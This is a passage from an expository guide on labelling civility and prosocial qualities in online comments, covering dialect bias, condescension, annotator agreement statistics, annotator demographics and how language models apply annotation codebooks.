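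*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) shows how to keep this uncertainty in the labels. Annotators labelled each post for harm twice, once as if the author was in the group and once as if the author was not, choosing 0, 1 or 0.5 for "uncertain". A site could remove posts that are harmful in both cases and send those that depend on the author to a human moderator. It shouldn't guess an author's race or sexuality from their writing, since those guesses would add errors.

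Dialect can cause mistakes even when a comment contains no slur. Chance and Chang cite earlier research in which hate speech classifiers associated features of African American English with toxicity. A speaker might write "They been living in that park" to mean that people have lived there for a long time. This isn't rude under any theory of politeness, so rewriting the definition won't help. Builders need to compare scores for comments that say the same thing in different dialects, and to include annotators who speak those dialects.

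### Courteous contempt

If Paul replies to Ruth, who lost her tent in the clearance, "I must say, you express yourself remarkably well", his reply counts as a compliment under a face-act scheme and raises her positive face. But Ruth might hear surprise that a homeless woman can write well. "Your English is excellent", said to someone who was born in the country, causes offence in a similar way. Researchers call such remarks microaggressions, meaning everyday slights that convey a prejudice, whether or not the speaker intends it.

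Lancaster University lists condescension and sarcasm as separate strategies of impoliteness. A sarcastic writer uses polite words insincerely and expects readers to notice. A condescending writer treats the other person as inferior and may believe the remark is kind. A codebook that tells annotators to check only whether the writer is sincere will help them find sarcasm, but they will miss much of the condescension.

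Whether a remark is condescending also depends on who says it to whom. "Do you need help writing that?" is a normal question from a teacher to a student but can be insulting the other way round. Jurgens, Seth and colleagues (2023), in *Your spouse needs professional help*, point out that studies of subtly offensive language often ignore this social context. They trained a model to predict whether a message would be inappropriate in each of 49 relationships, such as doctor to patient, boss to employee or sibling to sibling.

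The researchers then tried the model on TalkDown, a dataset of condescending Reddit comments. The model had no information about how the commenters were related, so they had it judge each comment as if it had been made in each relationship on the list. A second, simpler classifier learned which patterns of judgments went with condescension. For example, a comment that would be acceptable from a teacher but not from a student may be condescending.

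On data with equal numbers of condescending and other comments, this method had an average F1 of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for a version of BERT that used the text of the comments. When condescending comments were in the minority, as they are on most sites, BERT did better (0.68 against 0.62). The pattern of relationships therefore contains useful information, but it can't replace the text.

The same method was worse at detecting rudeness in the Stanford Politeness Corpus. On Wikipedia requests it was right 69% of the time, against 84% for the classifier that used words and politeness markers. Detecting politeness and detecting condescension seem to require different evidence, which is a good reason to label them separately. For condescension, annotators could answer the more specific question of what a comment implies about the person who receives it.

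### Anger at a real wrong

The Bridging Benchmark would probably label Dana's "Bullshit. Those tents were people's homes" as moral outrage, and therefore as divisive. But Ruth would more likely feel that somebody had finally taken her side.

The benchmark's definition of outrage doesn't include what the target did or whether the anger is proportionate. One of the published examples is "Plagiarism sickens me because its motive is vanity." In another, the writer hopes that someone who caused damage will get caught and have to pay for it. Both express outrage, but neither seems antisocial.

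There are still good reasons to track outrage. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues cite several studies by the psychologist William Brady and his co-workers, which found that approval encourages outrage, and that readers overestimate how outraged people are online and come to believe that groups are more hostile to each other than they are. They also cite evidence that users dislike how widely outrage spreads. A site that ranks comments by engagement could therefore make its readers seem angrier than they are, even if each angry comment is reasonable.

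But if readers overestimate outrage, annotators may too, since they also judge strangers from a few lines of text. Brady's findings describe what happens when outrage spreads, and they don't show that a particular angry comment is unfair or harms the conversation. They support limiting how much a ranking system promotes outrage, but are a weak basis for treating people who object to a wrong as attackers.

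Existing toxicity scores often mix attacks with comments that use toxic language to condemn them. *Toxicity on Social Media During the 2022 Mpox Public Health Emergency* used Perspective to study tweets about mpox, many of which targeted LGBTQ people or people of African descent. The paper acknowledges that it could not always distinguish attacks from condemnations. In an example from Chance and colleagues' data, one writer repeated several slurs to imitate people who use them, then swore at those people for talking that way. Perspective's score was 0.62 higher than the share of annotators who would have reported the post if its author belonged to the group the slurs target.

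A codebook can separate these comments by having annotators record who the anger is aimed at and whether the writer objects to what those people did or to who they are. Dana's outburst would then count as anger about an act. Annotators wouldn't have to decide whether the clearance was wrong, but they would need to read more closely than they do for a single outrage label.

### What annotators can't see

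Some comments are impossible to label correctly without knowing the relationship between speaker and listener. In Jurgens and colleagues' dataset, "You're so grown up now!" is appropriate from a grandparent but not from an employee to a boss. "Sorry, were we 2-0 against you? I forget" is acceptable between rivals but not between teammates. Annotators first judged whether anyone in that relationship would plausibly say the message, and then whether the listener would feel offended or uncomfortable.

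Perspective, which scores the words alone, found fewer than 10% of the inappropriate cases at a cutoff of 0.7. The researchers' best model, which was also given the relationship, found 74%, with an F1 of 0.70. It did particularly poorly with friends and siblings. Most of what they say to each other is acceptable, and it is hard to tell where teasing becomes hurtful.

The researchers used this model to estimate how much ordinary talk depends on the relationship between the speakers. In 47,801 lines of film dialogue, they changed who was supposed to be speaking to whom. About 19% of the lines that were appropriate in the film would have been inappropriate in a different relationship. This figure is rough, because film characters don't talk like people on a news site and the model tended to label too many messages inappropriate.

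Missing context can also make annotators appear to disagree about norms. When two annotators judged the same messages separately, alpha for appropriateness was only 0.46. On review, they found that many of their disagreements came from interpreting the message differently. After they agreed on the meaning and revised their answers, alpha rose to 0.92. The second figure is inflated because the annotators had discussed the cases, but the exercise suggests that people may agree about norms more than their first labels suggest.

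Exporting data can remove information that annotators need. Culpeper and colleagues first judged their 231 examples in a spreadsheet, but the export had dropped the labels showing who was speaking. All three struggled to interpret some lines, so they returned to the original software and judged everything again with the conversation visible. Dataset builders who download forum comments should check that their files still show which comment each one answers.

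Showing annotators the whole thread for every comment would be slow, and on some sites it would change few labels. To measure the benefit, a pilot can have annotators label 200 comments without context, then show them the preceding comment and the article's headline, after which they may change their answers. If they change only a few labels, the dataset's builders can show context only for comments that annotators mark as unclear.

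### Jargon and local politics

Annotators can misunderstand a conversation even when they can read all of it. Chance and colleagues describe a joke about people who want "a lemonade moment". Two annotators, both members of the group targeted by the slur they were judging, gave it opposite labels because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé, who released an album called *Lemonade*, and the other thought it was nonsense.

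Software makes similar mistakes. A post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once used the British slang word for them, which is also a homophobic slur. Perspective scored it 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would have reported it. It also gave a high score to a post that paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname. A language model trained on enough British slang and song lyrics may well recognise both, so this is one of the problems newer models are most likely to reduce.

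One annotator for the Bridging Benchmark said that knowing little about Canadian politics or Catholic teachings made some comments hard to understand. Another said that an Asian-American background and time abroad helped with comments about Hawaii and Japan. The researchers used the terms "Trudeau" and "Canada" to filter out comments. This spared the annotators some guesswork, but a classifier trained on the resulting dataset will have fewer examples of comments about Canadian politics, which it may later have to classify.

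The filter would also miss many comments. One of the team's published examples accuses "Tory" of closing social housing and complains about a "Liberal propaganda message" on the writer's "hydro bill". An annotator from Minnesota might assume that "Tory" meant the Conservative Party and "hydro" meant water. The writer probably meant John Tory, then mayor of Toronto, and an electricity bill. The published excerpt contains neither of the filtered words.

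A better fix is to give annotators the date, the newspaper's name and the article's headline, along with a glossary they can add to. They also need a way to mark comments they don't understand. Otherwise they have to guess, and their guesses enter the dataset as judgements about respect or compassion.

### Compassion for one group and hostility to another

An annotator could reasonably mark the comment about Tory as compassionate, outraged or both, because its writer worries about "hitting the most vulnerable the hardest" and also calls a politician a hypocrite.

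Giving each quality its own yes-or-no label, as the Bridging Benchmark does, lets annotators record both attitudes but not whom each one is for. These two invented comments show what gets lost:

- "My heart breaks for those families, sleeping in the rain because of the parasites on the council."
- "My heart breaks for those children, who can't use the park because of the animals camping in it."

Both writers express compassion and dehumanise somebody, so both comments would get the same two labels, even though the first writer sides with the people in the camp and the second describes them as animals. If a site adds up the labels to rank comments, compassion and alienation may also cancel out, giving both comments the same score as a neutral one.

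Scoring each span separately, as *Directed Social Regard* does, would distinguish the two comments but takes much more work. An easier option is to add two short fields to the annotation form, one for the people the writer supports and one for those the writer attacks. Annotators would fill them in only when a comment has both a positive and a negative label. This wouldn't capture how strongly the writer feels, but it would stop a classifier from learning to treat the two comments as the same.

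### A table for diagnosing misread comments

Dataset builders can use this table when a batch of labels looks wrong. Several of the repairs are suggestions not yet tested on prosocial datasets.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friendly replies count as insults | The codebook lists rude words without saying how people use them | Show the other person's response, and allow "friendly" and "can't tell" |
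| People who report abuse count as abusers | Annotators or software treat a quotation as the writer's own words | Add a label for quoted abuse |
| Reclaimed slurs count as hate speech | The rule assumes that the author is an outsider | Label each post for an author inside the group and one outside it |
| Comments in one dialect get worse scores | The training labels link the dialect with toxicity | Compare scores for comments with the same meaning, and recruit speakers of the dialect |
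| Compliments offend the people who receive them | The label records polite wording | Ask what the comment implies about the person, and label condescension separately |
| Objections to a wrong count as antisocial | The outrage label ignores the reason for the anger | Record the target and whether the anger is about conduct or identity |
| Labels change when annotators see the thread | The relationship or the preceding comment was missing | Restore the missing information, at least for unclear comments |
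| Agreement drops when a new batch arrives | The batch contains unfamiliar slang or politics | Provide the date, headline and a glossary, and allow "don't understand" |
| Comments with opposite sympathies get the same labels | The labels describe the whole comment | Record whom the writer supports and attacks, or score spans |

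## Measuring agreement and deciding whose reading counts

Dataset builders usually publish one number for agreement. It depends on the quality of the definition, but also on how common the label is, which disagreements the builders removed before calculating it, and whom they recruited as annotators. Readers tend to treat it as a measure of the definition's quality alone.

### How Krippendorff's alpha works

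Alpha compares how often annotators disagree with how often they would disagree by chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

With two annotators and a yes-or-no label, observed disagreement is the share of comments on which they differ. Expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random, without replacement, from all the labels they gave would differ.

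Suppose two annotators label two batches of 100 comments, marking each comment as compassionate or not, which produces 200 labels per batch. Compassion is rare in one batch and common in the other.

| | Rare | Common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both say "yes" | 2 | 46 |
| Both say "no" | 90 | 46 |
| They differ | 8 | 8 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Observed disagreement | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.113 | 0.503 |
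| Alpha | 0.29 | 0.84 |

In the rare batch, 12 of the 200 labels are "yes" and 188 are "no". The chance that two labels drawn at random differ is 2 × 12/200 × 188/199, or 0.113, so alpha is 1 − 0.08/0.113 = 0.29. In the common batch, half the labels are "yes", so chance would produce far more disagreement, and the same eight disagreements lower alpha much less.

Prosocial labels are usually rare, so alpha tends to be low even when annotators agree about most comments. In *PIVOTSBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand relationships between people, annotators gave exactly the same answer 86% of the time on one of the six dimensions, but alpha was only 0.64 because more than 70% of the items were neutral. Alpha can even fall below 0, as *Exposía* (2026) reports for rarely used criteria in judging students' writing. If each annotator in the example called two comments compassionate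 but chose different ones, they would agree on 96 of the 100 comments and alpha would be −0.02.

Some researchers consider this a flaw. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) reports that a growing number of authors have complained since 2013 about paradoxes in alpha and kappa. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to rare labels. AC1 would be 0.91 for the rare batch and 0.84 for the common one. But the rare batch's higher score is hardly justified, because when one annotator called a comment compassionate, the other agreed only a third of the time, compared with 92% in the common batch. The two mostly agreed about which comments were *not* compassionate, which is little use to a site that wants to find compassionate ones.

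A more serious problem is that alpha is very imprecise when a label is rare. If the annotators had agreed that just two of the eight disputed comments were compassionate, alpha would have risen from 0.29 to 0.54 in the rare batch, but only from 0.84 to 0.88 in the common one. *Agreement and Information in the Reliability of Coding* (2011) explains that labels that vary little provide little information about how reliable the annotators are. Dataset builders can label more comments or, like the makers of the Bridging Benchmark, add comments likely to have the quality. If they add such comments, alpha describes the enriched sample and not the site it came from. Publishing the counts behind the score helps, along with a confidence interval, which James recommends.

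For ratings on a scale, alpha also depends on how small and large disagreements are weighted. In Krippendorff's example, four people rate 12 items from 1 to 5. Alpha is 0.74 if every difference counts the same and 0.85 if larger differences count more. Dataset builders who report alpha for a five-point scale should therefore state which weighting they used.

No threshold for good agreement is universally accepted. James warns that annotators can agree because the guidelines are oversimplified or a tight deadline pushes them into superficial judgements. High human agreement also doesn't make a task safe to automate. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues found no correlation between human agreement on a task and the risk of drawing wrong conclusions from language models' labels (*Large Language Model Hacking*, 2025).

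### How disagreement disappears before release

Dataset builders usually combine or filter annotators' answers before release. This is often sensible, but it changes what the published figures show about the definition.

The most common method is to average the scores. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, collected two sets of 13 ratings of similarity in meaning for each of 353 word pairs. Alpha was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13, because individual quirks tend to cancel out. The higher figure shows that another 13 similar people would produce nearly the same averages, but not that any one of them could apply the definition reliably. An average can also hide a split, since an average of 3 on a five-point scale may mean that everyone chose 3 or that half chose 1 and half chose 5. Wong and Paritosh advise researchers to publish both alphas.

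Another method is to keep only the requests rated most and least polite. The Stanford Politeness Corpus and TyDiP use this method to test classifiers, leaving out the middle half of the requests. Their results support the claim that the labels work for clear cases. A site that scores every comment would also use the classifier on unclear ones, where its accuracy is unknown.

Some builders delete the items on which annotators disagree. If the builders in the example dropped four of the eight disputed comments from the rare batch, alpha would rise from 0.29 to 0.48, although neither annotator had changed a label. If they dropped all eight, alpha would be 1. The alpha figures for *Directed Social Regard* also come from filtered scores. Unless builders publish the alpha from before the deletions and the number of items they deleted, a high alpha may reflect only the deletions.

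Dataset builders can also remove annotators. A program called MACE estimates each annotator's competence, largely from how well their answers fit with everyone else's, so someone with an unusual but sincere reading can get a low score. *Moderation in the Wild* (Falk, Vecchi and colleagues, 2024) excluded annotators only if they had a low MACE score, had worked unusually fast and had got at most one of three control questions right. This removed six of the 90 annotators.

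Finally, experts can settle disputed items, as the two experts did when they revisited memes for *Beyond Hate*. This suits a technical construct such as intolerance, which most people have never had to define. But the final labels are then weak evidence of how anyone else would read the texts, and a classifier trained on them can't learn which texts the experts found difficult.

### A dataset that kept its disagreements

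Falk and colleagues published every annotator's answers. Their dataset, UMOD, contains 1,000 comments and replies from r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Between 7 and 10 crowd workers judged whether each reply acted as moderation, for instance by asking for evidence or correcting a mistake. They also rated each reply's constructiveness from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.12 for moderation and 0.07 for constructiveness, so agreement was barely better than chance.

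The definition of constructiveness may partly explain the disagreement, since it covers giving reasons, staying relevant and encouraging civil dialogue. One annotator might care most about tone and another about evidence, and both could claim to be following the instructions. Among the published examples, a polite request to explain the word "dangerous" averaged 3.1, while a reply that called someone's argument about techno music "basically as absurd as it sounds" averaged 4.0, perhaps because its writer then explained the skill involved.

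The averages still followed some patterns. The number of words was the strongest predictor of constructiveness, explaining about 21% of the variation, followed by how positive the reply was. Expressions of gratitude were the strongest sign of politeness in the Stanford corpus, but here they slightly lowered the score once the researchers accounted for other features. This may be because thanking someone can be polite without adding much to an argument.

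But the average for a single reply is not very reliable. Wong and Paritosh give a formula for estimating the reliability of an average of k ratings from r, the reliability of one rating:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.07, the average of nine ratings has a reliability of about 0.40, and reaching 0.80 would take about 53 annotators. These figures are rough because the formula is meant for a related measure, the intraclass correlation. They suggest that UMOD can show what tends to make replies seem constructive, but not whether a particular reply is constructive.

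Falk and colleagues analysed annotators' disagreements about moderation, but not why they disagreed about constructiveness. They measured disagreement with entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the vote is evenly split. Annotators disagreed more about replies that expressed personal opinions and less about constructive ones, although constructiveness made less difference when a reply was also subjective or negative in tone. The researchers' model explained 34% of the variation in disagreement. Agreement might be higher on ordinary replies, because they took half the replies from the most toxic quarter, expecting people to disagree about them.

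Each annotator had described moderation in their own words, and those whose descriptions were more alike disagreed *more*, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers suggest that these annotators had a more nuanced idea of moderation and noticed smaller differences. Alternatively, the descriptions may have been a poor record of what people thought, since many annotators had copied phrases from the guidelines before they started. In either case, annotators who can repeat a definition will not necessarily apply it the same way.

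### Who the annotators are

In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) tested whether people from different groups rate the same text differently. Their dataset, POPQUORN, has 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people who matched the US population in sex, age and race. Of these, 506 rated the politeness of emails from 1 to 5, as if a colleague had sent them. Some were original emails from the energy company Enron, and others were versions participants had rewritten to sound more polite. Agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.43. The table shows how far some groups' ratings differed from those of a comparison group.

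| Annotators | Compared with | Difference in rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | Asian | +0.19 |
| White | Asian | +0.06 |
| Women | Men | −0.04 |
| College degree | High school | −0.15 |
| Aged 25–29 | Aged 18–25 | +0.29 |
| Aged 30–34 | Aged 18–25 | +0.08 |
| Aged 50–54 | Aged 18–25 | +0.31 |

Pei and Jurgens argue that such differences are valid views and not mistakes. The differences are statistically significant but small. Rewriting the emails raised the average rating from 2.8 to 3.6, an increase more than twice the largest difference in the table. No theory of politeness would predict that the gap between annotators in their late twenties and those in their early thirties is larger than the gap between Black and White annotators. Each annotator rated 50 emails, and the analysis accounted for differences between emails but not for individual annotators' habits, so a few generous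 raters in one age band could create what looks like a generational difference.

In a second task, 262 people rated how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were. Black annotators' scores were about 0.29 points higher than White annotators'. Black annotators had also rated the emails as more polite, so they were not simply stricter or more lenient. The comments' existing scores, from an earlier dataset called Ruddit, correlated at 0.66 with the White annotators' averages but only at about 0.4 with those of Black and Asian annotators. Pei and Jurgens take this as a sign that White people probably did more of the original labelling.

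That may be true, but the makeup of the sample could also explain the result. Each comment had about nine ratings, most of them presumably from White people, and an average of many ratings is more reliable than an average of one or two. If a typical comment had six White raters and one Black rater, this imbalance alone could reduce a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.42. To compare groups fairly, researchers need the same number of raters from each.

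Annotators' beliefs can matter more than their demographics. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 Americans rate 15 posts, five of them anti-Black, and complete questionnaires about their attitudes. The more strongly people endorsed racist beliefs, the less racist they considered the anti-Black posts, with a correlation of −0.57. Conservatives also rated these posts as less racist than liberals did (−0.44), but Black and White annotators' ratings did not differ significantly. People with traditional values found swearing more offensive (0.25), so they would probably judge Dana's "Bullshit. Those tents were people's homes" more harshly.

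In a second study with 571 posts, conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberal annotators did. Annotators' race made no significant difference to their ratings of this dialect in either study, so recruiting a racially mixed group is not enough to balance the labels. None of the Bridging Benchmark's annotators described themselves as conservative, and bringing in people with other views would have required asking about politics during recruitment.

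*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a clear definition would remove these differences. In the study, 4,309 people from 21 countries rated English-language comments from two Jigsaw datasets, and half of them received a definition of "extremely offensive" language. The differences between eight world regions were smaller in this half but still significant. F, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, was 15.22 with the definition and 18.95 without it. The definition covered only the top of the scale, so a full codebook might reduce the differences further.

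Participants from Arab countries and Latin America gave the highest average ratings, and those from Oceania and the region around China gave the lowest. But region accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in ratings and country for 2.9%, compared with 39.5% for differences between individuals. Some of the individual variation was related to moral values. People who cared more than their compatriots about protecting others from harm tended to find the comments slightly more offensive. Everyone in the study was fluent in English, so the study may understate the differences between whole populations. James cites a 2024 study that found large differences between countries in how people label English hate speech.

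### One label, a distribution or a label for each group

Suppose ten annotators judge whether Paul's courteous defence of clearing the camp is respectful. Eight have always had a home, and seven of them say "yes". The other two have been homeless, and both say "no". The builders could publish any of these results:

| Form of label | Result for Paul's comment |
| --- | --- |
| One label | Respectful |
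| Distribution | 70% respectful |
| Label for each group | 88% among people who have always had a home, 0% among people who have been homeless |

A single label per comment works best when someone has to enforce a rule. A moderator must either remove a comment or leave it up, and a person whose comment is removed should be able to find out which rule they broke. Annotators can apply a rule they dislike, so many of their disagreements will come from mistakes or unclear wording, which the dataset's builders can correct. A single label also works well for a narrow question, such as whether a comment contains a quotation.

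Majority voting works badly when people understand the comment and the rule but still disagree. If 40% of all readers would call a comment respectful, a majority of five randomly chosen annotators would do so about 32% of the time. The label would then depend largely on which annotators were chosen. Sap and colleagues consider majority votes inadequate for labeling toxicity and suggest modeling how ratings vary between people.

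A distribution does this, and it is the best choice for ranking comments or choosing between a chatbot's replies. Software can treat a comment that 95% of people find respectful differently from one that 55% do, and builders don't have to present a divided response as a clear one. However, a distribution needs many annotators. Even with ten, a true figure of 40% would come out below 30% or above 50% about a third of the time. Careless answers also count as opinions unless the builders check for them. A small group has little influence on the total, so the 70% figure for Paul's comment does not show that both people who had been homeless objected to it.

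Separate labels for each group are most useful when a comment affects one group more than others, or when its members know something that outsiders don't. The annotators who judged reclaimed slurs from their own communities are an example. For Paul's comment, people who have been homeless have a strong claim to a separate label because he is writing about people like them. A representative sample of the public would contain too few of them to show the builders how the comment would affect those readers.

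Two annotators are also too few. Even if half of all people who had been homeless considered the comment respectful, two chosen at random would both say "no" a quarter of the time. The builders would need to recruit many more and check that the groups differ and that people within each one mostly agree. Davani and colleagues' results suggest that groups based on country or region alone would often fail this test. Grouping people by their relationship to the subject of the comment may work better, depending on the construct. Whoever runs the site must still decide which group's label to follow when the labels conflict.

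Builders don't have to make this choice for everyone who uses their data if they release the individual answers, which can't be recovered from a majority label. Falk and colleagues released these answers with anonymous identifiers and details of the annotators' backgrounds, alongside averages, majority votes and estimated probabilities. Anyone can calculate all three forms of label from records like these if each group has enough annotators.

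## Having language models apply the definitions

Collecting ten human answers for every comment is expensive, so many dataset builders now have a language model apply the codebook. But the model has already learned meanings for words such as "polite" and "toxic", and may apply those instead of the codebook's definitions. The two usually give the same label, so a high accuracy score doesn't show which the model used.

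### From codebook to prompt

A labelling prompt usually contains a short instruction, the codebook, the comment and a reminder of the answer format. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, recommend dividing every codebook entry into the same parts. An entry for "respect" might look like this:

| Part | Invented entry |
| --- | --- |
| Label | RESPECT |
| Definition | The writer shows regard or courtesy towards a view that differs from their own. |
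| Clarification | Conceding a point counts, even if the writer then disagrees. |
| Negative clarification | Praising someone who shares the writer's view does not count. |
| Positive example | "There's a serious case for clearing the park, but I come down against it." |
| Negative example | "Well said." |

This format raised the F1 of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 0.51 to 0.65 on news reports of US protests, but made almost no difference on party manifestos.

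A model may ignore parts of even a well-organized prompt. Halterman and Keith devised seven tests for this, four of which need no human labels. In one, they changed the order of the categories, which should not affect the answers. All four models they tested (Mistral-7B, Mistral-NeMo-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B), which were small even for 2024, changed some of their answers. In another test, they added a rule that a category "does not apply if the document discusses an elephant" and a remark about elephants to the document. The label should change only when both additions are present, and Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B did poorly on this test.

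### Swapping the definitions

A more direct test is to attach each definition to the wrong label. If the definition of a march appears under "rally", a model that follows the codebook should label a march as a rally. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mistral-7B followed the swapped definitions for only 11% of protest reports and used the labels' original meanings for 56%. The larger Llama-3.3-70B followed the swapped definitions for about 25% of a smaller sample.

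Training the models on human labels made them more accurate without making them follow definitions better. After training on each of three datasets, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B kept to the original meanings 5 to 29 percentage points more often. They became reliably better at following the swapped definitions in only one of the six model-dataset pairs. A model trained on old labels may therefore keep applying the old definition after the dataset's builders revise it.

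Labelled examples in the prompt can have the same effect. When Mishra and colleagues gave every definition a new label but left the old labels on the examples, Mistral-7B's F1 under the new scheme was about 0.02. Relabelling the examples to match raised F1 to between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the dataset. Builders who change a definition need to check every example that goes with it.

This is a strange task, though, and a person told to call marches rallies might make mistakes too. Dataset builders more often have to choose between two sensible definitions. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) tested how much that choice matters with newer models by replacing one published definition with another and counting how many labels changed. For comparison, they reworded a definition without changing its rules.

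| Model | Protest: different definition | Protest: same definition reworded | Hate speech: different definition | Hate speech: same definition reworded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39.5% | 5.6% | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 44.1% | 8.7% | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 47.1% | 12.0% | 2.9% | 1.4% |

The models used the protest definitions. One text described about a dozen people outside a high school. All three models counted it as a protest when the definition required three participants, rejected it when the definition required 50, and gave the minimum as the reason.

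The hate speech test shows little about how the models treat comments on which the definitions conflict, because most of the 600 randomly sampled comments were harmless by any standard. No model labelled more than 3.3% of them, or about 20 comments, as hate speech under any definition. A similar test of "respect" or "compassion" should use borderline comments.

A model can change its labels when the definition changes and still make mistakes. Two of the definitions of assassination were identical except that one required the victim to die, so any text that met the stricter definition also met the broader one. Yet a model did not accept 5–10% of the texts under the broader definition that it had accepted under the stricter one. Mamaev and colleagues also sent Sonnet up to 50 texts at a time. When they resubmitted one batch of claims for a fake news label, all 50 labels changed. Labelling comments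 one at a time avoids these batch-wide changes.

### Toxicity under a borrowed definition

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, ran a swap test on toxicity, which is closer to prosocial labels. They gave nine models definitions from the wrong dataset, such as a definition of hate speech for a dataset about toxic game chat. The models, all from early 2025 or earlier, included GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-2.5-72B and several from the Llama and Mistral families.

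Narrow definitions, which required an attack on a group, lowered the share of comments that the models flagged by 7–12 percentage points, and the broadest ones raised it by 9–13. But average accuracy varied only from 76% to 83% across the wrong definitions, compared with 82% for the right one. One wrong definition did slightly better than the right one, perhaps because the human annotators hadn't followed their own definition closely. The models' stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whichever definition they had, so a builder couldn't use it to detect that they had pasted in the wrong one.

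The researchers first gave the models only the name of the label, then added definitions, examples or automatic improvements to the prompt. These additions corrected only 35% of the initial errors, and only 21% of those about which a model had been more than 90% confident. Any disagreement with the dataset's label counted as an error, so some of the errors that remained may have been mistakes by the people who labeled the data.

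Casanova and colleagues also suggest a quick way to choose a model. They prompted each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, then measured how closely the answer resembled each dataset's definition. On a given dataset, models whose answers were closer to the definition tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.41 after accounting for differences between datasets.

### How labels change a study's conclusions

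Researchers often use labels to compare groups, for example to find out whether one party's supporters are less civil than another's. When a language model assigns the labels, the choice of model, prompt or settings can lead to a wrong conclusion. Baumann and colleagues call this "LLM hacking", whether or not the researcher intended it.

They took 37 labelling tasks from published datasets, including two on whether requests are polite. They had 18 models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o families label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same statistical test on the human labels and on each model's labels and compared the conclusions.

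With GPT-4o's labels, the test found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, it missed 32% and reversed 4%. The researchers average the two kinds of case to get an overall risk:

(26% + 32% + 4%) ÷ 2 = 31%

This was the lowest risk of any model. The highest, for Llama-3.2-1B, was 50%, barely better than the 53% for labels assigned at random.

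A second group of people would sometimes overturn a borderline result too, so language models don't account for all of that 31%. Models have also improved since. But high accuracy offers limited protection, because the errors may still fall unevenly on the groups being compared. On some tasks, models with an F1 above 0.93 still had a risk above 50%.

Researchers can also easily get a false result on purpose. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. This was still true for 70% when only the seven best models were used. Baumann and colleagues therefore want researchers to register their model and prompts in advance and to report every combination they tried.

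The researchers compared 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the risk. With 100 human labels and no model labels, false positives fell to around 10%, compared with 30–40% when they simply combined human and model labels. Statistical corrections reduced false positives to the expected level, but the share of real differences missed could rise by as much as 60 percentage points. Researchers who want to detect small differences still need many human labels.

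### Politeness strategies and hidden opinions

*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) uses language models as both writers and annotators. People and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B) wrote short replies to someone who wanted feedback on a poem, a presentation or something similar. The instructions gave the speaker's real opinion, rated from zero to three hearts, and usually a goal, such as being kind or informative.

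Human judges preferred the model's reply in 66% of comparisons. But the models used more negative politeness, such as hedging, than people did, even when the speaker liked the work and people tended to hedge less. If a dataset's polite examples come from such models, a classifier trained on it may associate politeness with more hedging than people use.

To identify politeness strategies, Zhao and Hawkins had GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet mark the polite words in 1,248 replies and choose strategies from a fixed list based on Brown and Levinson's theory. The researchers then checked every label by hand. The models sometimes gave the same words different labels in similar replies, or used strategies that weren't on the list. The researchers corrected whatever didn't fit the definitions, but the final labels keep the models' answers for words whose politeness was doubtful. People can avoid being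 influenced by a model's answers by labelling a sample before they see them.

A newer model, GPT Luna 5.6, matched the researchers' labels on 70% of 135 replies (kappa 0.59). Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, report that it found all 31 blunt replies but only one of 14 off-record ones, which hint at a criticism. They think it missed the rest because, unlike the original annotators, it didn't know the speaker's opinion. "It was interesting" is a veiled criticism if the speaker gave the work zero hearts, but the model saw only the words. Even a perfect reader would have trouble judging such replies from the words alone, so the low score on off-record replies is weak evidence about the model's grasp of politeness.

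### Moral values and trained classifiers

In *MFTCXplain*, moral labels were much harder for the models. The dataset has 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese, labelled for hate speech and for ten moral categories, with up to three categories per tweet. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B reached an F1 of up to 0.84 for hate speech but generally stayed below 0.35 for the moral categories, even when given examples or told to reason step by step.

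Some of this gap arises because choosing among ten overlapping categories is harder than answering one yes-or-no question. Except in Portuguese, only one person labelled each tweet, so we don't know how often a second person would have agreed. One annotator chose "degradation" for a tweet that called liberals mentally ill, but another could reasonably have chosen "harm".

Classifiers trained on human labels have scored higher on other moral datasets, including an F1 of 0.76 on the English-language Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus. The texts and categories differ, so the two scores can't be used to judge how a trained classifier would compare with GPT-4o on the same comments.

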